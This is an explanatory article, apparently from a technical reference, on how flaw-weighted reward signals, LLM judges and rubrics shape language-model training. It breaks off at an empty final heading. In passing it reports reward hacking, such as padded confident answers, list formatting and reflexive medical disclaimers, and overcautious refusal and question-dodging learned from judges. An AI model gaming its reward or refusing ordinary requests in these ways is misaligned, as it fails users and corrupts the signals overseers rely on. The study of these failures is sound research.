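# Reward signals that penalize flaws more than they reward excellence

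## Background: how a reward signal trains a language model

A reward signal is a number that a training procedure assigns to a language model's answer. Training makes answers with high numbers more probable and answers with low numbers less probable. Developers use reward signals to turn a program that merely continues text into an assistant that answers questions. In a flaw-weighted reward, a defect lowers the score more than a merit of equal size raises it. There are good reasons to want this, since no elegance of style makes up for a wrong dose in a medical answer. But a reward can also end up flaw-weighted without anyone intending it.

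### From continuing text to answering questions

Language models begin with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict masked or future words in a huge amount of text (Xiao and Zhu, *Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2026). The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it handles a question as text to continue rather than a request to answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that model further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

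Supervised fine-tuning is the first part of that further training. Developers collect prompts and good answers, then train the model to predict the answers word by word, just as in pretraining. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model whose recipe much of the field copied, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage; Tülu 3 used about a million. The method gives the model answers to imitate but cannot mark an answer as bad. Penalties enter only in the later stages, which compare or score whole answers.

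### Turning preferences into a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies that judgement. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), annotators ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking yields pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected.

Developers then use the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The usual method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

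P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimizing −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) summed over all the pairs.

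Under this formula, adding ten points to every score changes nothing, so the zero on a reward model's scale has no meaning and a negative score is not in itself a penalty. Whether the signal penalizes flaws more than it rewards excellence depends on how far a flawed answer scores below an ordinary one, compared with how far an excellent answer scores above it.

The formula also produces larger score differences when more annotators agree. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer a plain answer to one with an obvious error, while 73% prefer a vivid answer to the plain one, because tastes in vividness differ. The fitted scores then put the answer with the error three points below the plain answer and the vivid answer one point above it. Nobody chose that ratio, which arises because people agree about mistakes more readily than about style. Lambert makes a related point about prose in Interconnects'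 *Why AI writing is mid*, arguing that developers optimize for an average user and that, because users disagree about what good writing is, the averaging suppresses quirks.

### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning can start once there is a reward model. The model in training (the policy) writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure uses the scores to update the policy. Lambert describes a simple rule underlying the various algorithms, in which each answer receives a weight. A positive weight makes the answer more likely in future, a negative weight makes it less likely, and a larger weight of either sign changes the likelihood more.

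Left to itself, this process goes wrong, because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, optimizing such a stand-in improves the real objective early in training and then damages it, even as the reward model's scores keep rising. The typical symptom is a long, confident-sounding answer that helps nobody. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a charge on the policy for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. ("KL" stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The policy then maximizes

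average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where β (beta) sets the strength of the charge. A large beta keeps the policy near its starting point and a small one lets it chase the reward. This problem has an exact solution, even if real training only approximates it:

best policy(answer) ∝ reference model(answer) × e^(reward / β)

With beta at 1, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7, and a deduction of three points divides them by about 20. With beta at 0.5, the factors are about 7.4 and 400. Two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference model.

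Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities relative to the reference model's. Training then uses the preference pairs directly and widens the gap in this reward between chosen and rejected answers.

InstructGPT used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which in its usual form needs another large network just to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many developers now use for training on reasoning tasks. Here the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. The weight on answer i, called its advantage, is

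A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every word of an answer receives the same advantage. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. If all the answers score the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

To see what a heavier penalty does in this formula, suppose answers come in groups of four, where an ordinary answer scores 0 and an excellent one scores 1.

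| Group of four answers | Score of a flawed answer | Advantage: excellent | Advantage: ordinary | Advantage: flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One excellent, two ordinary, one flawed | −1 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| One excellent, two ordinary, one flawed | −3 | +1.00 | +0.33 | −1.67 |
| One excellent, three ordinary | (none) | +1.73 | −0.58 | (none) |

When a group has as many flawed answers as excellent ones and the penalty for a flaw equals the reward for excellence, ordinary answers score exactly the average, and the update pushes their probability neither up nor down. If the penalty is three times the reward, the average falls below the ordinary answers' score, and training makes those answers more likely. In a group with excellent answers but no flawed ones, ordinary answers score below the average, and training makes them less likely.

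### Judges and rubrics as sources of reward

Preference data from people is expensive, so developers increasingly use an LLM judge, an existing language model that they prompt to score, compare or check answers. A well-known judging prompt, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, lists helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity among the criteria for comparing answers, and includes an instruction not to favour an answer for its length or position. Lambert reports that LLM judges still tend to perform worse than purpose-built reward models on reward-model benchmarks. But they are convenient, because developers can change the judging criteria by rewriting the prompt.

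Rewards for mathematics and code often don't depend on taste, because a program can check the answer and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Rubrics extend this idea to tasks without a checkable answer. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, often written for one prompt, that a judge scores one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the right-or-wrong check as a special case, a rubric with one item. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the basic form of the reward as a weighted sum, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … , where each s is the judge's score on a criterion and each w is its weight. Rubrics are also useful when a program can check the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), another survey, cites work in which rubrics penalize spurious steps in a mathematical argument whose final answer is correct.

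One of Lambert's examples is a rubric for grading answers to a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit on ancient mysteries. Five of the ten criteria are hard rules, such as that the answer must list exactly five artifacts and that each must come from a different culture and period. The other five are principles such as clarity, engaging language and the absence of irrelevant detail. The rubric contains no negative numbers. But if the judge marks each criterion only as met or unmet, a competent answer could meet all ten, and a brilliant answer could then score no higher.

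Rubrics do not have to penalize flaws more than they reward strengths. A template for science questions, also in Lambert's book, gives each essential, important or optional item a weight from 1 to 5, and each common pitfall a weight of −1 or −2. Under those weights, a single pitfall can lower the score by less than one satisfied item raises it.

### Blandness and mode collapse

The worry about rewards that penalize flaws more than they reward excellence is that they teach the model to take no risks. For example, a bold answer might gain one point when it succeeds and lose three when it fails. If it succeeds half the time, it loses one point on average, so a plain answer worth zero scores higher. People who raise this worry usually have two different outcomes in mind and often treat them as one.

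Blandness means acceptable but ordinary output, with few answers of high quality. Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* gives the example of five-paragraph essays, which AI can now write to an A+ standard. The essays are lifeless, even though a marker would find nothing in them to correct.

Mode collapse occurs when the policy concentrates on a few near-identical answers even though many good ones exist. When users asked one early OpenAI model for a random number up to 100, it favoured 97, though almost any other number would have been just as good. A single answer of 97 is fine, so the fault appears only when someone asks the same question many times.

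Quality and variety are separate properties of a model's writing, since a model could write a thousand different dull essays or the same superb poem every time. They are easy to conflate. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026), for instance, describes preference training as forcing models onto "safe, homogenized" outputs, where "safe" concerns quality and "homogenized" concerns variety. Improving one does not necessarily improve the other. Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026) found that the prose of a model trained against sameness had become less predictable but not necessarily better. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) lowered the predictability of a model's stories in two ways, and both produced broken stories often enough to fail a quality threshold set in advance.

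Flaw-weighting predicts blandness more strongly than it predicts sameness. A score that gives every sound answer the same mark doesn't reward excellence, so it should lead to bland answers. But in the solution to the KL-penalized problem, answers with equal marks keep their original relative odds, so the same score gives the policy no reason to settle on one sound answer out of many. If the policy does settle on one, the cause is probably something else. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an early post on this behaviour, first suggested RLHF as the cause. It was later corrected to attribute the collapse in the model it discussed to another training method, although RLHF seems able to cause collapse too. Another possible cause is typicality bias, which is annotators' preference for familiar-sounding text. The extent of the sameness is also in dispute. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial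 Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) challenges a prominent report of sameness within and across models.

### Four places where flaws can come to weigh more

Flaws can get extra weight from what the judge notices, which criteria developers write down, how they combine and shape the scores, and how strongly training lowers the probability of failed responses.

Judges can be too lenient or too harsh. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes failures in working systems, including judges that overrated code for its tidy names and helpful comments and gave too little weight to defects that appear only when the program runs. Another judge failed an agent for not flagging a stray punctuation mark, treating a cosmetic typo as more important than a three-year commercial lock-in. Models trained on judges' scores pick up such habits. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*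 (2026) found that when judges share a doubt, the model trained on their scores learns to refuse, and that using several judges does not remove the problem.

The choice of criteria can skew a reward toward penalizing flaws even when the judge assesses every answer correctly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that adds written penalties to a preference-based reward during training. For creative writing, these included penalties for dialogue that sounds profound but goes in circles (added at step 10), garbled text (step 15) and stories that run far past their natural end (step 25). These are real faults worth catching, but each penalty gives the policy one more thing to avoid, while any credit for a good story still has to come from the original preference score.

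The penalty for an error can also depend on how the score is calculated, even when the same judge finds the same error. The science template subtracts one or two points for a pitfall. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, the good points in an answer earn partial credit according to their weights, but a single confirmed pitfall cancels that credit and the credit for a correct final answer.

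The training update comes last and can undo the effects of earlier steps. In the GRPO example, tripling the penalty made training favour ordinary answers, but only in groups that still contained a flawed one. Once the flawed answers had gone, excellent answers got the strongest push in the table. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, that push would have been the same if excellence had been worth a tenth of a point. The other steps can also offset one another. If the judge seldom detects the faults a rubric lists, even heavy penalties will do little to discourage bold answers or improve safety. A mild rubric can still punish boldness severely when the judge mistakes unusual answers for wrong ones. No single step shows the net effect, so anyone who designs or judges a score has to examine each one.

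## Working out what the shape of the score favours

Whether a reward is flaw-weighted depends on the curve from quality to score, not on whether the scores are negative. A scheme that gives sound answers 0 and faulty answers −1 trains the same model as one that gives sound answers 1 and faulty answers 0. Two small calculations show most of the curve's effect on a policy.

### Why a negative score is not a penalty

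The zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary, both in the formula for fitting a reward model and in training on its scores. PPO, GRPO and similar methods weight each answer by its score minus a baseline, such as the group average in GRPO. Adding ten points to every score also raises the baseline by ten, so the weights don't change. An answer that scores −2 becomes more likely if the rest of its group scored −4.

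Adding c points to every reward also leaves the exact solution to the KL-penalized problem unchanged. It multiplies every answer's weight by e^(c/β), and that common factor cancels because the probabilities must sum to one. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) tested this by subtracting a reference score for each prompt from the reward, with no other changes, and found no change in performance.

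Doubling every score changes the exact solution in the same way as halving β. A comparison of two rewards at the same β may therefore reflect differences in their scale as much as in their shape.

### Curves that avoid risk and curves that seek it

A score is linear in quality if each extra point of quality adds the same amount to it, concave if each point adds less than the one before, and convex if each adds more. A concave curve is steep at the bottom and flattens towards the top. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) interprets these shapes using economics. Someone who maximizes an average score avoids risk if the curve is concave, seeks it if the curve is convex, and is indifferent to it if the curve is linear. The same holds for a policy, because training also maximizes an average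 score.

Suppose a model can write in a plain style, which always produces an answer of quality 6, or in a bold style, which produces a 9 with probability 0.6 and a 2 with probability 0.4. The bold style is slightly better on average, at 6.2.

| How the score depends on quality | Average score, plain | Average score, bold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, measured from 5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Linear, measured from 10 | −4.0 | −3.8 |
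| Measured from 5, shortfalls count double | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Pass (1) at 5 or above, fail (0) below | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Moving the zero from 5 to 10 makes every average negative but leaves the bold style ahead by the same 0.2. Doubling the shortfalls puts the plain style ahead. A milder penalty would too, since the plain style leads once a point of shortfall counts more than about 1.17 times as much as a point of surplus. To match the plain style, the bold style must succeed 57% of the time on the linear score, 70% with doubled shortfalls and 77% with tripled shortfalls.

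The position of the bend in the curve affects which style scores higher, though the position of zero does not. If the bend is at quality 2, neither style falls short and the bold style wins. If it is at 9, no answer exceeds the standard, so doubling the penalty only makes the straight line steeper and the bold style wins again. The doubled penalty favours the plain style only when the bend lies between about 2.5 and 8.3, so a very high standard can favour boldness more than a moderate one does.

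### When the policy can tell good answers from bad

In that example the policy has to commit to a style before it is clear how the answer will turn out. But training also teaches a model which bold moves work. As the model gets better at choosing them, bold moves become less risky, and the extra probability that the score gives an excellent answer over an acceptable one matters more.

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05, and their qualities are 6, 6, 2 and 9. The exact solution makes each answer's final probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β). The last column of the table gives the entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. It is 0 if one answer has all the probability and 1.39 if all four are equally likely.

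| Reward | β | First ordinary answer | Second ordinary answer | Flawed | Excellent | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | 50% | 25% | 20% | 5% | 1.16 |
| Pass 5, fail 0 | 1 | 62% | 31% | <1% | 6% | 0.84 |
| Quality itself | 1 | 28% | 14% | <1% | 57% | 0.97 |
| Quality, shortfalls below 5 doubled | 1 | 28% | 14% | <1% | 57% | 0.96 |
| Quality itself | 0.5 | 2% | 1% | <1% | 96% | 0.18 |

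The pass/fail reward nearly eliminates the flawed answer but leaves the three sound answers in their original proportions of 10 to 5 to 1, so the excellent one stays at about 6%. Its share is still 6% when we optimize harder, with a β of 0.5, and *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves that no value of β would raise it relative to the other two. The output stays ordinary and keeps whatever variety the reference model had among its sound answers.

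Rewarding quality directly raises the excellent answer's probability to 57%. It also leaves the policy slightly more varied than pass/fail does, since it gives more probability to an answer that used to be rare. Halving β puts 96% of the probability on that one answer, which is mode collapse caused by a reward for excellence. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two answers become equally likely when the gap in reward equals β times the gap in the logarithms of their reference probabilities. Here the excellent answer is as likely as the most common one when β is about 1.3, and more likely when β is lower. In practice β is often far lower. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two answers with equal reference probabilities about 10^43 times as likely.

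Doubling the penalty for shortfalls was enough to make the bold style the worse choice in the first example, but it doesn't reduce the excellent answer's reward in the second. A steep penalty at the bottom of the scale deters boldness only to the extent that the policy can't predict which attempts will fail. Flat reward at the top of the scale is a more lasting problem, because even a policy that predicts perfectly gets no more reward for a 9 than for a 6.

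### What the calculations assume

Both examples assume that the judge's scores match true quality, and the second also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, but neither assumption is safe.

The model can learn only from answers that are sampled during training. If the policy gives the excellent answer a 5% chance, a group of eight samples contains it about a third of the time. Sampling can also destroy variety that the exact solution would preserve. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. Equal rewards should have kept the model's original odds between the two. Across a range of β values, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the two numbers, in most cases 1, which the untrained model already favoured.

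That result weakens the claim that a pass/fail score preserves variety. The score does preserve it at the optimum, but in practice only a weak KL penalty holds the two numbers at their original odds, and chance imbalances between them can grow. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related argument that maximizing average reward itself creates the pressure towards one answer, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. A later section covers other causes of collapse.

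An inaccurate judge changes the conclusion from the second example more drastically. Suppose the fourth answer is worth 3, but the judge gives it a 9 because it is long and sounds confident. The linear reward then puts 57% of the probability on a bad answer, while pass/fail leaves it at 6%. This is the main reason some researchers deliberately flatten the top of the curve.

### Flattening the top with a log-sigmoid

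Wang and colleagues start from a reward model of the Bradley-Terry kind and replace its score r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, chosen to be good enough. Far below the reference, an extra point of r adds almost a full point of u. At the reference it adds half a point, and four points above it adds less than 0.02.

The formula follows from a definition of training's goal. An answer counts as good if people would prefer it to the reference answer, and the trained policy should weight each answer by its chance of being good, raised to the power 1/β. The exact solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β), so it gives this weighting only if the reward is the logarithm of the chance of being good. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that logarithm is log σ(r − r_ref).

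The practical argument concerns answers that are already good. If one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, training on the raw score with β at 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer relative to the other by 10, while training on the transformed score multiplies them by 1.01. A reader would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. For the four answers in the table, a log-sigmoid score with the reference at quality 5 and β at 1 leaves the excellent answer at 8%, close to the pass/fail result. But the curve never becomes completely flat, so lowering β to 0.1 raises the excellent answer to 56%.

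The transformation also changes the result of adding two scores. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another beats it 45% and 99% of the time. Their raw scores add up to the same total. The transformed scores make the balanced answer about 1.8 times as likely relative to the other, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the chances of being good on each count. This is a softer version of the gates covered in a later section.

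Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using Anthropic's public data on helpful and harmless dialogue. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of the scores for the starting model's answers to each prompt. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". Two separate evaluator models, neither used as the reward, preferred the results of the transformed reward to those of the raw reward at every distance from the starting model. The transformed reward also reduced two tricks that the raw reward encouraged, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. The method depended on where the bend was placed, and it did worse than the raw reward when the reference was zero for every prompt.

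The paper does not measure diversity, but it does report the spread of reward-model scores. At a matched distance from the starting model, the transformed reward produced fewer very low scores and fewer very high ones. Wang and colleagues interpret the missing high scores as a reduction in reward hacking, meaning answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. They may well be right, but losing excellent answers would also reduce the number of high scores, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two. An appendix reports that training on the raw harmlessness reward, which has no flat top, led to repetition. As the model moved further from its starting point, it began to give similar answers to different questions, most of them advising the user to talk to a therapist, lawyer or other professional.

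A later comparison was less favourable to the log-sigmoid reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on several versions of the reward. A judge then compared each trained model with the starting model, and the win rates were adjusted for length. A rate of 50% means no change. The model trained on the raw reward won only 0.1% of comparisons. The log-sigmoid version won 47.6%, so it prevented that collapse but produced no clear gain. The paper's own method, which uses σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm, won 70.8%.

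Removing the logarithm flattens the bottom of the curve as well as the top, so a terrible answer scores hardly worse than a bad one. By this measure, the better curve was the one that penalized the worst answers less. But the flatter shape may not explain all of the improvement. Rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1, based on the lowest and highest seen so far, achieved a 67.0% win rate with no bend in the curve. Shrinking the rewards makes the KL penalty relatively stronger, and Fu and colleagues found separately that a stronger KL penalty improved the win rate. Their main measures are win rates, benchmark scores and answer length, none of which would reveal a loss of variety.

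### Penalizing shortfalls and flattening the top together

Maura-Rivero and colleagues base their curve on the Inada conditions, a set of assumptions in economics about how much satisfaction people get from a good. An extra loaf of bread means a great deal to someone who is starving and almost nothing to someone with a full larder. Their transformation has a threshold τ, a penalty factor k and a curvature γ:

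- above the threshold, score = ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), which becomes ln(r − τ + 1) when γ is 1
- at or below the threshold, score = k × (r − τ)

When k is 1 and γ is 0, the formula returns the original reward, apart from a constant. A search over a small set of values selected k = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0. These settings double shortfalls, just as in the first worked example, and add a logarithm. If we apply this curve to the four answers with the threshold at 5 and β at 1, the excellent answer gets about 14%.

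Maura-Rivero and colleagues used Gemma 2B and the same Anthropic data. They transformed only the harmlessness reward, added it to the unchanged helpfulness reward, and compared the trained model with one trained on the plain sum. A larger Gemma model judged the comparisons. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transformation won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. They then removed each half of the transformation in turn. In the table below, a tie counts as half a win, and 0.50 means a model did as well as the one trained on the plain sum.

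| Curve applied to the harmlessness reward | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfalls doubled, top flattened | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Shortfalls doubled only | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Top flattened only | 0.57 | 0.27 |

In the middle row, doubling the penalty for harmful answers without flattening the reward made the model both more helpful and more harmless, which should reassure designers worried about heavy penalties. Flattening the top of the harmlessness reward without doubling the penalty made the model less helpful, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues attributed to its dodging questions. They don't explain why it did this. A flatter reward offers less for extra caution, so one would expect the model to dodge less often.

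There are other reasons to be cautious about these figures. The plain-sum model was easy to beat because it had learned to exploit its rewards. When asked for ideas about food and culture, it replied with pleasantries and a string of medical disclaimers. The threshold was also fixed at zero, which has no meaning on that scale, and the same choice did harm in Wang and colleagues' test. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider a threshold chosen by experiment more principled and scalable than one that varies with the prompt, but they also report that the results are somewhat sensitive to the settings. Neither their paper nor the log-sigmoid paper measures diversity.

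### Training for the worst case or the best

Designers can also leave each answer's score alone and change what training maximizes, replacing the average score with a quantity that depends more on the worst outcomes or on the best ones.

One risk-averse choice is conditional value at risk, the average score of the worst share of outcomes. If that share is 40%, the plain style in the first example scores 6 and the bold style 2, however good the bold style's successes are. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this measure to train GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models, to avoid toxic or negative text. It reports better results than ordinary RLHF on all prompts, including the harmless ones. That would be unusual, because extra penalties on low scores usually reduce average performance, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) note in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable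 Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. They add that a penalty acts directly only on answers the policy produces, so it has less effect as bad answers become rare. They therefore train a second model to find such answers, and in small-scale tests this gave fewer bad outputs for a given average reward. The right degree of caution also depends on the use, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single policy whose aversion to risk the user can set after training.

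Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, go the other way. For each prompt they maximize

(1/λ) × log(average of e^(λ × reward))

This is the ordinary average when λ is close to zero. It approaches the best reward available as λ grows, and the worst as λ becomes more negative. With quality as the reward, the bold style scores 8.5 and the plain style 6 at λ = 1. At a mildly negative λ of −0.1, the bold style drops to 5.6, below the plain style.

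They do this because pretrained models start with strong habits. In a toy problem with 100 options, they started a policy near an option worth 0.6 when another was worth 1.0. With ordinary training the policy stayed at 0.6, but with λ at 4 or more it found the better option. They also trained several open models on mathematics and measured pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, and pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is right. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one training set, their method raised average pass@1 from 26.6% with GRPO to 28.6%, and pass@32 from 45.3% to 48.3%. For the smaller 1.5B version, pass@1 barely changed and pass@32 rose from 37.5% to 42.0%. A very large λ slows learning, and they recommend setting it to 2.

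These gains are weak evidence about rewarding excellence, because answers in mathematics are scored only as right or wrong. With two possible scores, a convex curve cannot favour an excellent answer over a merely good one. Instead, λ changes how much weight each prompt gets. Compared with ordinary training without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, setting λ to 2 gives a prompt that the model gets right once in 16 attempts about five times the influence of one it gets right 15 times. The curve could separate excellent from good answers in writing or other graded tasks, but Jiang and colleagues did not test these.

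Jiang and colleagues found that their method produced more distinct final answers per problem than GRPO, but most of these problems have one correct final answer, so many of the additional ones must be wrong. Theory also gives reason to doubt that seeking risk is enough to keep output varied. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, show that with a single fixed reward, even training for the best of several attempts has an optimal policy that always gives the same answer. They instead draw the reward at random from several that favour different answers, as different readers might, and credit a set of attempts with its best score under each. In the simplest case, where each reward favours one answer and all the rewards are equally likely, the only optimal policy divides its probability equally among the favoured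 answers.

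## Testing whether a judge notices flaws, merits or both

Every curve in the last section converts a quality score into a reward, and a judge supplies that score. If the judge detects defects more reliably than merits, the reward will penalize flaws more than it rewards excellence, even when the curve is a straight line. Designers can check for this before training by having the judge score answers whose differences they already know.

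### A test with planted differences

The test starts with 100 sound, ordinary answers to the kind of prompt the model will face. Each answer has two altered copies, one with a single planted defect, such as a wrong date or a missing step in an argument, and one with a single planted merit, such as a more telling example or a reply to an objection that the original ignored. The test also includes 100 answers that are sound but unusual in form or approach, each paired with an ordinary answer that human readers rate as equally good. The judge scores all the answers one at a time, in random order.

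A defect counts as caught if the altered copy scores below the original, and a merit counts as noticed if the altered copy scores above it. An unusual answer that scores below its ordinary partner counts as a false alarm. The results below are invented to illustrate how to read the test.

| Comparison | Invented result | 95% range for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught | 88 of 100 | 80–93 |
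| Merits noticed | 61 of 100 | 51–70 |
| Unusual answers marked down | 35 of 100 | 26–45 |

The result for merits is weaker than it looks. A judge that can't detect merits but rarely gives two answers the same score will still rank the better copy higher about half the time. Designers can estimate how much of a result is noise by submitting some answers twice without changing them. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same judges twice on the same input, with some randomness in their output, and 6–9% of the verdicts changed.

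The planted changes should also be similar in size, or the judge may catch more defects because the defects are bigger. Human readers can rate the copies, and designers can keep the pairs in which both changes move the readers' ratings by about the same amount. The copies need similar lengths too, because a judge may reward a merit only for the extra words it takes. Recording how far each score moves also helps, because a judge that notices defects and merits equally often may still deduct three points for a defect and add only one for a merit.

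### What the results would teach a policy

Suppose the judge with the invented results deducts one point for each defect it reports, real or not, and adds one for each merit it notices. This score nominally weights flaws and merits equally. A plain answer scores 0. A bold answer that fails contains a real defect and loses 0.88 points on average. A bold answer that succeeds gains 0.61 for its merit but loses 0.35 to false alarms because it looks unusual, for a net score of 0.26.

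With a perfect judge, boldness would raise the expected reward if it succeeded more than half the time. With this judge, it has to succeed more than 77% of the time. The gap between the detection rates for defects and merits raises the threshold from 50% to 59%, and false alarms raise it the rest of the way. A perfect judge would have the same effect if the penalty were 3.4 points for every point of reward.

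False alarms also do more lasting damage than a steep penalty for real failures. A policy can avoid that penalty by learning which unusual choices work, but false alarms penalize the choices that work. Even a policy that never fails earns 0.26 for a merit in an unusual answer and 0.61 for the same merit in an ordinary one, so it learns to give ordinary answers.

Other combinations of results would teach other habits.

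| Defects caught | Merits noticed | Unusual answers marked down | Likely effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most | Few | Many | Avoids errors and anything unfamiliar |
| Most | Few | Few | Avoids errors, with little push towards better work |
| Few | Most | Few | Takes risks and leaves its mistakes in |
| Few | Few | Few | Learns whatever else moves the score, such as length |
| Most | Most | Few | Improves without losing its range |

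### Harsh marks for grammar and spelling

Essay marking provides much of the evidence that judges give too much weight to surface errors. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared marks from five open-weight models with human marks on three large collections of student essays. On a five-point scale, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, marked English learners about one point lower than people did on grammar and on writing conventions. For cohesion, or how well the parts of an essay connect, the gap was only 0.12 points. In another collection, the same model marked content slightly higher than people did.

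But a harsh marker does not necessarily produce a reward that weights flaws more than merits. If a judge takes a point off every essay's grammar mark, the deduction cancels in training. The weight on flaws depends on how far the mark falls when an essay gains an error, which the study did not measure. The model's grammar marks varied less across essays than the human marks did, with a standard deviation of 0.54 against 0.69. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating the average gap from a small set of human-marked essays and correcting for it. That would be fairer to students, but it would not change what a policy learns, because the correction is the same for every essay.

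The harshness also depended on the instructions. On a separate collection of essays, where the model gave each essay one overall mark out of six, a full marking guide reduced the gap from 0.39 points to 0.05. The models also had no information about the students' ages or first languages, which human markers often take into account.

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what the planted-pair test measures. The study compared six GPT and Llama models with human markers on about 5,300 essays. A grammar checker found at least one error, most often in spelling, in every essay that received the top human mark. The models often gave these essays lower marks than people did and mentioned the errors in their feedback. They gave higher marks than people did to short, thin essays that at least addressed the question. A policy trained on such marks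 would learn to write clean prose, with less reward for developing an argument.

Mathew and colleagues reached this explanation by reading the essays on which models and people disagreed most. They didn't change the errors and mark the essays again, so something else about those essays could have lowered the marks. In a planted-pair version, a researcher would correct the spelling in a top essay and measure how far its mark rises.

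Even accurate marking can favour clean prose if the marking scheme gives it enough points. In Park and Han (2026), *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, three human judges, all students of Korean language and literature, used a 100-point scheme to mark six essays by school students and 24 by language models. The models' essays averaged 71.8 points and the school students' 53.4. Two of the 16 criteria, spelling norms and a suitably formal register, made up 44.7% of that lead. The school students' essays scored highest on creativity of content and natural phrasing, and tied for highest on creativity of expression.

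These figures come from one sample with only six student essays. The readers had also helped write the marking scheme after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed the source of each essay as they marked it.

Spelling and register contributed most to the models' lead over the students, but they would have little effect in training. All 72 ratings of the models' essays reached the maximum for spelling, and 70 reached it for register. GRPO compares a policy's answers with one another, so a criterion that they all satisfy has no effect on the update. Criteria such as creativity and natural phrasing could still separate those answers, but the readers agreed only weakly on these two.

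### Lenient marks for errors that need checking

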